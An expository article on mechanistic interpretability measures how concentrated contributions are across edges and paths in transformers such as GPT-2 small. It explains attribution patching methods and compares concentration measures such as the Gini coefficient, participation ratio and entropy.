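# How concentrated contributions are among the routes through a transformer

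## Nodes, edges and paths in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A transformer's components sit in layers, and information from the text can reach the output through a great many combinations of them, so one can write the prediction as a sum with a term for each route. Even a small model has far more routes than anyone could list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, would like most of these terms to be negligible, because a person can check an explanation that involves a few dozen routes but not one that involves trillions. How many terms are negligible has to be measured, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts as a route and how one measures its share.

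Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers like it because it is tiny by current standards, which lets them test its connections one at a time.

### From tokens to logits

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. GPT-2 small, for instance, splits the year 1732 into "17" and "32". They are trained on next-token prediction, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as predicting the token that is statistically most likely to follow a given sequence.

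The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. This vector starts a running sum, one per token position, called the residual stream. GPT-2 small then has 12 layers, each with an attention step followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step. The attention step consists of 12 parallel heads, which move information between positions. Each head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position up to and including that one, turns the matches into weights (the attention pattern), and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the "values". The MLP applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

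Heads and MLPs only ever add to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their whole analysis on this property. Since no component overwrites what came before, the input to any component is just the embedding plus the outputs of everything earlier. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one of the vectors in the sum, and layers 3 to 8 need not pass it on. (Another component can still cancel it, by adding its negative.)

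A transformer can be read as a graph because its components add their outputs to a running sum, which later components take as input. The nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the output, and an edge joins each node to every later node whose input includes its output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the model does not compute anything edge by edge when it runs. It keeps only the running sum, and the edges are a way of splitting that sum up afterwards.

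### How many edges and how many paths

GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the embedding and the output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) derives the number of edges between them, which can also be counted by hand. A head in layer 1 has one node before it, the embedding. A head in layer 2 has 14, and each further layer adds 13 more. Every head has three inputs, because an earlier node's output can affect its query, key or value. An MLP has one input, but its sources also include the 12 heads in its own layer.

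| Edges ending in | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | (1 + 14 + 27 + … + 144) × 12 heads × 3 inputs | 31,320 |
| MLPs | 13 + 26 + … + 156 | 1,014 |
| Output | 144 heads + 12 MLPs + 1 embedding | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

Most of these edges (28,512) run from one head to another. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), a study of which heads in GPT-2 feed which others, has the same number of candidates.

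The total still depends on how one defines nodes and edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives 2,041 edges for the same model, which is the figure one gets by treating each attention layer as a single receiver with one input (870 + 1,014 + 157). Conmy and colleagues instead draw query, key and value as separate nodes. This adds edges that Li and Janson regard as placeholders, since cutting one amounts to ablating the whole head. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every node a copy at each token position and arrives at roughly 590,000 edges for one family of short prompts. One per cent of the edges in the same model could therefore mean about 20, 325 or 5,900 edges.

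Paths are chains of edges from the input to the output, and there are vastly more of them. Take a single layer with attention step A and MLP step M, and suppose for the moment that both are linear. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) expands such a layer, acting on a vector v, as

(1 + M)(1 + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv.

The four terms are a path that skips both steps, one through attention only, one through the MLP only and one through both. Every step that adds its output to the stream at least doubles the number of paths. In GPT-2 small, the attention step has 13 choices (12 heads, or skip) and the MLP step has 2. That makes 26 combinations per layer and 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, paths over twelve layers. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024), a theoretical study of a simplified transformer, labels each path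 by one head per layer. For GPT-2 small that would give 12¹², or about 9 × 10¹², paths. The larger count also includes paths that skip attention in some layers or pass through MLPs.

Only one of these paths runs directly from the embedding to the output. It can capture only which token tends to follow which, and Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack". Another 156 paths pass through a single component, and the rest pass through two or more.

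Paths very likely contribute unevenly to a prediction, since an even split would give each about one part in 10¹⁷, but it is an open question how uneven the split is and whether a few paths account for most of the prediction. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) start by expecting only a small part of the graph to be important for any one prediction. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that a small subgraph typically accounts for most of the significant paths in their graphs. However, terms that are each too small to notice might still matter together, because there are so many of them. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of possible two-head chains grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of three-head chains with the cube.

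Counting edges can also give a different answer from counting paths, because a circuit with few edges can contain an enormous number of paths. The edge from the embedding to the output lies on only one path. The edge from a head in layer 1, through the head's value input, to the MLP of the same layer lies on one in every 26 paths, or nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ paths.

### Why the sum is not exact

The expansion above assumed linear steps, but real transformers also have nonlinear ones. Suppose a unit with inputs x and y outputs x + y − 1, or zero if that is negative. When x = y = 1, the output is 1. Removing either input drops the output to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it. But supplying either input alone also gives 0, so each seems responsible for none of it. No single correct split exists, so the shares a method reports depend on how it was designed to divide the output.

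A transformer is nonlinear in three places: attention, normalisation and the MLPs. In attention, the output is linear in the values once the pattern is fixed, but the pattern depends nonlinearly on the queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues handle this by imagining two runs of the model, one that records every attention pattern and a second that uses the recorded patterns as constants. In a model with no MLPs, and leaving normalisation aside, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and the path sum is exact for that prompt. Normalisation rescales the vector before each step, and this scaling must also be fixed at its recorded value. The MLPs are harder, because their activation function prevented Elhage and colleagues from extending the expansion through them. One must either approximate each MLP by a linear function around its current input or replace it with something more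 tractable. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a trained substitute made of more interpretable units.

A path sum with frozen attention patterns tracks what a head moves but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model as it completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the opening "N", and found that the word "National" had almost no influence on the answer "DAG". They suspect that its contribution ran through the attention patterns, which their method leaves out. The frozen sum also has no terms for edges that end in a query or a key, which make up two of every three edges into a head and 20,880 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* restores these terms approximately by linearising the product of pattern and values into two parts, a change in the pattern with the values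 held fixed and a change in the values with the pattern held fixed.

### Two recurring tasks

A contribution has to be to something, so researchers pick a narrow behaviour and a number that measures it. They often study the same two behaviours, partly because GPT-2 small can perform both.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect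 the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The prompt reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. Performance is the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, which was 81.7% for GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues found that MLPs in the last four layers account for most of the increase in the probability of later years, while seven attention heads supply the start year.

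Each task comes with clean prompts, like those above, and corrupted prompts, which are nearly identical but lack the information that decides the answer. For IOI, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. For greater-than, the usual corruption changes the start year's last two digits to "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads mattered for the "01" prompts as for the originals, presumably because predicting a number above 01 still requires a comparison. When they used "00" instead, the heads specific to the task became less important. The choice of corruption, as well as the task, therefore affects which parts of the model look important.

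### Attribution, ablation and circuits

Ablation is the more direct way to measure importance. It replaces a component's output and tracks how the number of interest changes. The simplest replacement is zero. Others are the component's average output, its output on a random other prompt, or its output on the matching corrupted prompt, which is often called activation patching. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of what the component contributed. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value gives later layers false information, for instance because it conflicts with everything else in the stream. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least harm. On IOI, for the median head or MLP, this constant caused only 11.1% of the loss caused by zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss caused by mean ablation. This suggests that a large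 part of the importance measured by the cruder ablations is a side effect of the ablation.

Ablation is also slow, since each edge needs its own run of the model. Attribution estimates the effect from quantities that a few runs supply for all edges at once. In Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the attribution score of an edge is

(corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient,

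where the gradient is the rate at which the chosen number changes as the edge's activation moves away from its clean value. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover the whole graph. The price is a straight-line approximation to a curved function. When Syed and colleagues compared scores with true patching effects on a third task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27) and attribution overstated the effects roughly twofold. Their scores still picked out the edges of known circuits well, so the ranking seems more trustworthy than the sizes. That matters for concentration, where the sizes are the point.

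Some attribution methods don't need a corrupted prompt. Ferrando and Voita score each vector arriving at a node by how close it is to the node's total, then scale the scores to sum to 1. On IOI, this method found the known heads and several others that were active on every prompt, including corrupted ones. Patching misses these always-active heads because they do the same thing in the clean and corrupted runs. It measures what separates a prediction from a near-identical alternative, while Ferrando and Voita's method measures everything that went into the prediction.

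A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that someone claims produces a given behaviour. To test the claim, Hanna and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, run the model on a clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted run. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is faithful. They put a number on this with

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the circuit's score, b the whole model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than corruption throughout. Values above 1 can occur, since some components push against the right answer and a circuit that omits them may beat the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, use the same ratio and still include IOI among their tasks.

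The original IOI circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, and the greater-than circuit reached about nine tenths of the model's probability difference. Both tests were more lenient than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running as normal, and the greater-than circuit starts at its seven heads, whose own inputs stayed clean. Neither figure subtracts the corrupted baseline, so they are not on the same scale as the ratio above.

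## How to measure concentration

Concentration is a property of the whole list of scores, unlike a faithfulness ratio, which evaluates one chosen circuit. Researchers measure concentration with several formulas, which can lead to different conclusions about the same list. We can compare them using ten invented edge scores, all positive for now: 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. They add up to 100, so the largest edge has a share of 0.40 and the smallest 0.01. We call the shares p₁ to p₁₀, from largest to smallest.

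### Several formulas, one list

The concentration curve is the running total of the shares, starting from the largest:

C(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ.

Here C(k), the share of the score held by the top k edges, rises from 40% for one edge to 60% for two, 80% for four and 90% for six. The size of the smallest set holding a share q is the first k at which C(k) reaches q. It takes two edges to reach half of the score, six to reach 90% and nine to reach 99%. This measure is the easiest to explain, but it depends on the choice of q. The same list looks concentrated when q is 50% and not at all concentrated when q is 99%.

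The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, condenses the whole curve into one number. Plot C(k) against k/N, the fraction of the N edges used so far. Equal shares would give a straight diagonal line, and the coefficient is twice the area between that line and the actual curve. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give a formula which, with ranks counted from the largest share, becomes

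G = 1 − (2/N) · Σ pₖ (k − ½).

For the ten edges, G = 0.53. G would be 0 if all the edges had equal shares, and 1 − 1/N, or 0.9 for ten edges, if a single edge had the whole total.

The participation ratio comes from physics, where it counts the sites over which a wave spreads. *Information Flow in Interaction Networks* (2011), a study of signalling between yeast proteins, defines it for any list of numbers x:

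participation ratio = (Σ |xᵢ|)² / Σ xᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

The ratio is 5 for five equal numbers, 2 for two equal numbers and three zeros, and about 2.8 for the list 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16. For the ten edges, it is 4.4. The study uses the ratio to decide how many proteins to draw in its diagrams. *Localized and delocalized modes on random geometric graphs in 1D* (2025) uses the same name for a version that starts from wave amplitudes and squares them before taking shares. That formula gives 1.9 for the raw edge scores.

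Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 0 when one edge has the whole total and ln N when all N edges are equal. For the ten edges it is 1.81, which is hard to interpret directly. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of how ecologists measure biodiversity, recommends using the exponential e^H, called an effective number. Here it is 6.1, so the list is about as spread out as six equal edges. The book supports this choice with the example of a continent that has a million equally common species and loses 90% of them. Entropy falls by only 17%, less than the 21% it falls when a community of four equally common species loses one. The effective number falls by 90% and 25%, the same as the share of species lost in each case.

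The number of nonzero items, e^H and the participation ratio all belong to one family, the Hill numbers. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) writes the member of order a as

Dₐ = (Σ pᵢᵃ)^(1/(1−a)).

Order 0 counts the nonzero items (10 for this list), the limit at order 1 is e^H (6.1), and order 2 is the participation ratio (4.4). Higher orders give more weight to the largest shares. Hurley and Rickard regard the plain count as useless on noisy data, because an edge with a score of one millionth counts as much as the largest. Counting only edges above a minimum score fixes this, but the result then depends on the minimum chosen.

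### Zeros and duplicates

The measures differ most when the graph changes, for example when someone adds 90 edges with a score of zero or splits every edge into two edges with half the score each.

| Measure | Ten edges | 90 zeros added | Every edge split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set holding 90% | 6 (60%) | 6 (6%) | 12 (60%) |
| Gini coefficient | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Participation ratio | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
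| Entropy | 1.81 | 1.81 | 2.50 |
| Effective number (e^H) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. Two of the criteria correspond to the changes in the table. Duplicating the list should not change the measure, and adding zeros should make the list count as sparser. These criteria make sense for measuring what fraction of a graph matters, but they are less helpful for finding how many edges a person would have to read. The same ten edges account for the whole total in the first two columns, yet the Gini coefficient rises from a middling value to nearly its maximum. Since the edge count of GPT-2 small depends on how the graph is defined, a high Gini coefficient or a low edge fraction may reflect a large number of edges that contribute nothing.

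Papers can also compute measures with the same name differently. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores how strongly a learned feature promotes each vocabulary token, then applies a softmax before computing entropy. The softmax exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to 1, so the result depends on the units of the scores. For the ten edges, the effective number is 1.0 if they are written as 40, 20 and so on, because the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the first edge, but 9.9 if they are written as 0.40, 0.20 and so on. The paper also computes its Gini coefficient over the top k scores only. Using only the top five edges here lowers the coefficient from 0.53 to 0.38.

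### Heavy tails

A claim that scores are heavy-tailed concerns the distribution they come from. By the usual definition, as Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz (2013), in *powerlaw*, explain, a heavy tail is one that no exponential bounds: the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. If scores followed an exponential distribution, the top 1% would hold 5.6% of the total. The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the power law, whose density is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the share W held by the top fraction P when α is above 2:

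W = P^((α−2)/(α−1)).

If the density of scores follows a power law with exponent α, the top 1% of scores would hold 10% of the total for α = 3, 22% for α = 2.5 and 66% for α = 2.1. For α of 2 or less, the share of any top fraction approaches 100% as the list grows. Heavy-tailed scores can therefore be only mildly concentrated, so knowing the exponent is more useful than knowing that the scores are heavy-tailed.

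A straight line on a histogram with logarithmic axes is a common test for a power law, but it is not enough to establish one. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed) and an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. Fitting a line to the histogram also gave poor exponents, between 1.19 and 1.5 for data whose true exponent was 2.5. For edge scores, an error that large would change the estimated share held by the top 1% from a fifth of the total to nearly all of it.

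Their own procedure has three steps.

1. Estimate the exponent from the n values above a cut-off m, using α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m), and choose the cut-off at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, fit each one again, and find the fraction that lie farther from their own fit than the real data lie from theirs. If the fraction is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
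3. Compare the likelihood of the data under the power law with the likelihood under rival distributions.

With 100 values or fewer, the procedure could not reject the power law even for samples drawn from lognormal and exponential distributions, so it would be useless on ten edges.

Alstott and colleagues treat the exponential as the minimum alternative to test against a power law, since there is little reason to call data heavy-tailed if a power law fits them no better than an exponential. For the sizes of American electricity blackouts, the power law's fit is not significantly better (p = 0.15). The lognormal is harder to rule out. It fits the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* as well as a power law does, and it arises whenever many positive random quantities multiply together. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compares power-law and exponential fits for a transformer's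 weight matrices and finds that some are clearly heavy-tailed. However, weights are the same for every prompt, and a few large weights need not mean that a few edges dominate a particular prediction.

### Scores that cancel

Real attribution scores can be positive or negative, because some edges push against the prediction. If the ten edges have scores of +40, −20, +10, −10, +5, +5, −4, +3, −2 and +1, the positive scores sum to 64 and the negative ones to −36, which leaves a net effect of 28. The largest edge then has 40% of the absolute score, 62.5% of the positive score and 143% of the net effect. A paper could correctly report any of these figures as the edge's share.

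When scores have mixed signs, the concentration curve can also fall as edges are added. As a share of the net effect, the running total is 143% after one edge, 71% after two and 107% after three, so "the smallest set holding 90%" no longer has a clear meaning. Taking absolute values makes the curve rise steadily again, but the shares no longer reflect the effect on the output. With scores of +50, −50 and +1, the last edge has about 1% of the total absolute score but accounts for the entire net effect, because the other two cancel.

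Papers differ in how they handle negative contributions. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values of edge weights before computing shares. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which traces credit through a transformer back to the input tokens, divides each token's signed credit by the total positive credit. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* also includes only positive scores in the denominator of its top-k share. Because these two totals leave out negative scores, a component with a large suppressing effect doesn't reduce the others' shares.

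Cancellation can also happen inside a single score, because a component may affect the output directly and, with the opposite sign, through later components. *AtP* (2024), a study of attribution patching, looked at three important components that the standard method had scored far too low. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which means that indirect effects had cancelled 81% and 92% of it. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation doesn't explain its low score. Setting the gradient to zero at a later layer breaks up the cancellation. Without this step, such components score near zero and contributions look more concentrated than they are.

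Contributions can also cancel when an edge combines several paths. If one path contributes +5 and another −4, their shared edge scores 1, but the paths' absolute scores sum to 9. Shares of absolute score therefore depend on how much cancels before absolute values are taken.

### Share and sufficiency

A faithfulness test checks whether a set of edges is sufficient, meaning that it works alone. A sufficient set doesn't necessarily hold a large share of the score, or vice versa.

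When both inputs are 1, the earlier unit that outputs x + y − 1 needs both of them, since either one alone gives an output of 0. If it output x + y capped at 1 instead, either input alone would give the full output. An even split gives each input a 50% share in both cases, so every measure of concentration computed from these shares has the same value for both.

A set has a third property, necessity, if the output fails when only that set is ablated. In the capped unit, each input is sufficient but neither is necessary. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, test sufficiency and necessity separately, and their results show that high-scoring edges can be far from sufficient. When they ranked the edges of the language model OLMo2-7B by the size of the vector each one carries, the smallest sets of top-ranked edges reproduced the model's output very poorly.

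### From edge shares to path strengths

Several attribution methods, including Ferrando and Voita's, scale the scores at each node so that the incoming shares sum to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of the shares of its edges. This is the probability of following that path in a random walk that starts at the output and moves backward to an input token, choosing each incoming edge with probability equal to its share. Every such walk ends at an input because the graph has no loops, so the strengths of all paths sum to 1.

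The entropy of the paths then follows from the entropies of the individual steps. Suppose the output takes shares w₁, w₂, … from its source nodes, and let Hᵢ be the entropy of the paths from the input to source i. The chain rule for entropy, which *Entropy and Diversity* proves, gives

H(paths) = H(w) + Σ wᵢ Hᵢ.

Each Hᵢ splits in the same way, one step further back. Repeating this back to the input gives a sum of the nodes' entropies, each weighted by the probability that the walk visits that node. *The Entropy of Conditional Markov Trajectories* (Kafsi, Grossglauser and Thiran, 2012) derives a version of this result for random walks in general. One application is measuring how predictable a traveller's route is.

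For example, suppose the output takes 0.8 directly from one token and 0.2 from an attention head, which takes 0.25 from each of four tokens. The entropy is 0.50 at the output and ln 4 = 1.39 at the head, but the walk visits the head only a fifth of the time. The path entropy is therefore 0.50 + 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.78, and the effective number of paths is e^0.78 = 2.2 out of five. A node with very scattered inputs adds little to the path entropy if few walks reach it.

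### Ten steps with two edges each

A chain of ten steps, each with two incoming edges of shares 0.9 and 0.1, has 20 edges and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. The larger share can represent the skip past a component and the smaller the route through it. A path that uses j of the weak edges has strength 0.9^(10−j) × 0.1^j, so the strongest has 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. The ten paths with one weak edge have 0.039 each and bring the total to 74%. The 45 paths with two weak edges have 0.0043 each, and 39 of them take the total past 90%, for 50 paths in all. Each step has an entropy of 0.325, so the path entropy is 3.25 and the effective number of paths is e^3.25, or about 26.

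| Measure | 20 edges | 1,024 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest item | 9% | 35% |
| Smallest set holding 90% | 10 (50%) | 50 (4.9%) |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Participation ratio | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Effective number | 13.8 | 25.8 |

Both columns describe the same graph. The paths are far more concentrated than the edges as a fraction of what exists, but less concentrated by count, with 50 paths to read against 10 edges. The participation ratio is also a count, but it makes the paths look more concentrated because it gives so much weight to the single strongest path. The paths also have a much longer tail than the edges, which come in only two sizes. This tail comes from multiplying edge scores along each path, the same mechanism that produces a lognormal distribution, so heavy-tailed path strengths are not evidence of heavy-tailed edge scores.

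Pruning all but the ten strong edges retains 90% of the edge score but leaves only one path, which has 35% of the path strength. Removing a single weak edge reduces the path strength by 10%, so keeping 90% of it requires 19 of the 20 edges. The 50 strongest paths together use all 20 edges.

With the same shares at each step, a deeper model has more effective paths, but they are a smaller fraction of all its paths. GPT-2 small has 24 steps, counting attention and MLP separately. If the shares at each step were 0.9 and 0.1, the strongest path would hold 8% of the total, and the effective number of paths would be about 2,400 out of 16.8 million. That is about 95 times as many paths to read as in the ten-step chain, but only about 0.015% of all paths, compared with 2.5%.

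## How edge scores are distributed

Edge scores from real models are less clear-cut than the 0.9 and 0.1 in the last example. Most published scores come from Syed and colleagues' edge attribution patching (EAP) or later corrections to it. These methods only estimate the effect of ablating each edge, so estimation error may account for some of the shape of a score distribution.

### Scoring every edge at once

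For one pair of prompts, EAP works as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run backward from the chosen number, such as the logit difference, on the clean prompt. This gives the gradient of that number at the input of every node.
4. For each edge from u to v, subtract u's clean output from its corrupted output and take the dot product with the gradient at v's input.

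In symbols,

EAP(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(x),

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's clean and corrupted outputs, L is the chosen number and x is the clean prompt. If L is the logit difference, a negative score means that corrupting the edge would hurt the right answer, so the edge supports it.

One backward pass is enough because a node's input is the sum of the edges entering it. The same small change to any of those edges has the same effect on the input, so they all share one gradient. In GPT-2 small, 157 nodes send output to 445 inputs (three per head, one per MLP and one at the end), and each of the 32,491 scores is the dot product of one of 157 differences and one of 445 gradients. In larger models, the dot products take up most of the computation. According to *AtP*, they already require more computation than the passes in Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model. *Reinforcement Learning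 Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) replaces each edge with zero, so it doesn't need a corrupted prompt or its forward pass.

### Averaging the gradient

The gradient at the clean prompt may poorly predict the effect of a large change in activation. Suppose the metric equals an edge's activation up to a cap of 1. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the true effect is −1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives this important edge a score of zero. If the activation is 0.5 on the clean prompt and 2.5 on the corrupted one, the true effect is +0.5, but the gradient at 0.5 is 1, so EAP gives +2, which is four times too large.

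EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from the 2024 paper by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/S) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/S)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to S.

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and S is the number of steps. With S = 1 the formula reduces to EAP. With S = 5, and assuming the activation moves in equal steps along with the embeddings, the capped examples get scores of −0.8 and +0.8, which are closer to the true values but not exact.

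Hanna and colleagues used five steps for EAP-IG, which makes it about five times slower than EAP. They found that averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts worked about as well on five of six tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from taking gradients somewhere other than the clean prompt. EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence between the model's original and altered output distributions as its measure. EAP cannot, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean prompt, so every gradient is zero.

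### What the scores look like

Syed and colleagues plotted histograms of EAP scores for three tasks, separating the edges in each task's manually found circuit from all the others. The standard deviations below are in the units of each task's own measure, so only their ratios can be compared across tasks.

| Task | Edges in the known circuit | Other edges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.1403 | 0.0083 | 17 |
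| Greater-than | 0.0270 | 0.0022 | 12 |
| Docstring | 0.8054 | 0.2127 | 3.8 |

In all three tasks, most edges score close to zero. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit score below −0.25 or above 0.25, but that is still far more than a normal distribution would produce. With a standard deviation of 0.0083, the most extreme of 32,000 normally distributed scores would be around 0.035, and 0.25 is 30 standard deviations out. Those six edges, about 0.02% of the graph, account for at least about a sixth of the total squared score outside the circuit. On the docstring task, which uses a four-layer model without MLPs, scores separate circuit edges from the rest much less clearly.

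The IOI scores also have two tails with different causes. Name mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and the edges leaving them have mostly negative scores, with a mean of −0.09. Negative name movers suppress the correct name, and the edges leaving them have mostly positive scores, with a mean of 0.31. Edges from the heads that detect the repeated name or steer attention away from it have scores centred near zero, but their standard deviations, between 0.05 and 0.10, are several times that of edges outside the circuit.

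Histograms like these depend on how one combines scores across prompts and token positions. If an edge helps on one prompt and hurts on another, the two effects cancel in a signed average, so *AtP* takes absolute values before averaging. Summing absolute scores over positions can rank an edge with small effects at many positions above an edge with one large effect, as *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* points out. This would make the scores look more evenly spread than they are at any single position.

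### Is the tail real?

On the docstring task, where the model is small enough to ablate every edge, EAP scores correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27). Syed and colleagues based their estimate of a twofold overstatement on the best-fit line's slope of 0.53.

When two sets of numbers correlate weakly, the slope falls below 1 even if both are equally spread out. Dividing the slope by the correlation (√0.27 = 0.52) gives the ratio of their standard deviations, which is 1.02. The scores were therefore no more spread out overall than the true effects, but many large scores were on the wrong edges. Edges picked for their high scores had, on average, about half the effect their scores implied, because picking high scores also picks overestimates. The share of the total held by EAP's top edges thus overstates those edges' true share, although the true effects, ranked by their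 own size, might be just as concentrated.

The most extreme outliers look like products of the approximation. All the outliers that Syed and colleagues examined were edges from the embedding. As they gradually moved such an edge from its clean to its corrupted value, the effect rose and then levelled off, as in the capped example, while EAP extended the initial slope in a straight line. They suggest that the model never normally receives blends of embeddings as inputs.

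EAP-IG improves the top of the edge ranking more than the rest. Hanna and colleagues found that its scores correlated above 0.8 with true patching effects on all six of their GPT-2 small tasks, and that EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's average error was only slightly smaller than EAP's, and its top edges matched the true ones better only in lists of up to about 50. In a subject-verb agreement task, EAP missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP. Circuits without this edge failed almost completely, so a score near zero does not always mean that an edge is unimportant.

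Missed edges and inflated outliers make edge scores look more concentrated, while small errors on thousands of irrelevant edges make them look less concentrated. An average error of 0.001 per edge in GPT-2 small would add up to about 32, more than eight times the logit difference of 3.80 that Hanna and colleagues measured on IOI. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The approximation can also work well in one model and fail in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) measured the correlation between the two kinds of patching in models that control robots from images and text. It was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

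A direct test is to patch the top-scoring edges and measure how much performance falls. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) did this with the top 400 edges in four fine-tuned models. Performance fell by 79–86%, which suggests that the top edges do matter. But patching 400 random edges also reduced performance by 44–67%. Llama-2-7B, the largest of the models, has about 1.6 million edges when counted the same way as GPT-2 small's, and patching 400 random ones still reduced its performance by 52–58%. That is hard to reconcile with a graph where nearly every edge contributes nothing. Either low-scoring edges matter more than their scores suggest, or the patching itself does damage.

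### What newer methods change

Most newer methods keep the dot product but replace the gradient with something better. *AtP* addresses attention heads whose pattern is saturated, meaning nearly all the weight is on one token and small changes to a query or key have almost no effect. It recomputes the attention pattern exactly for each changed query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. Almost two thirds of GPT-2 small's edges end in a query or key, so this could remove many false zeros. For edges, *AtP* omits its other correction, which zeroes the gradient one layer at a time, because effects that cancel within a node already appear as separate edges leaving it.

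*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) lists several alternatives. Relevance patching replaces gradients with coefficients that pass credit back through each layer, and another method corrects the gradient through attention and normalisation. The paper's own method patches a few components exactly, uses the errors in their estimates to build a correction, and applies it to the rest.

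*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds the next term of the expansion. For a change δ in an activation,

true effect ≈ ∇L · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The second term accounts for most of the error, and one can compute it without building H. It would not help with the capped example, where the response is a straight line on either side of the cap, but real activation functions usually bend more smoothly.

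Some methods also rescale the scores. Ferrando and Voita's method makes the scores entering each node sum to 1, so an edge can score highly even if it enters a node that hardly matters. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues could not build circuits by taking the highest-scoring edges and instead searched outward from nodes already in the circuit. A histogram of these scores combines shares of different totals, so its values are not directly comparable across nodes.

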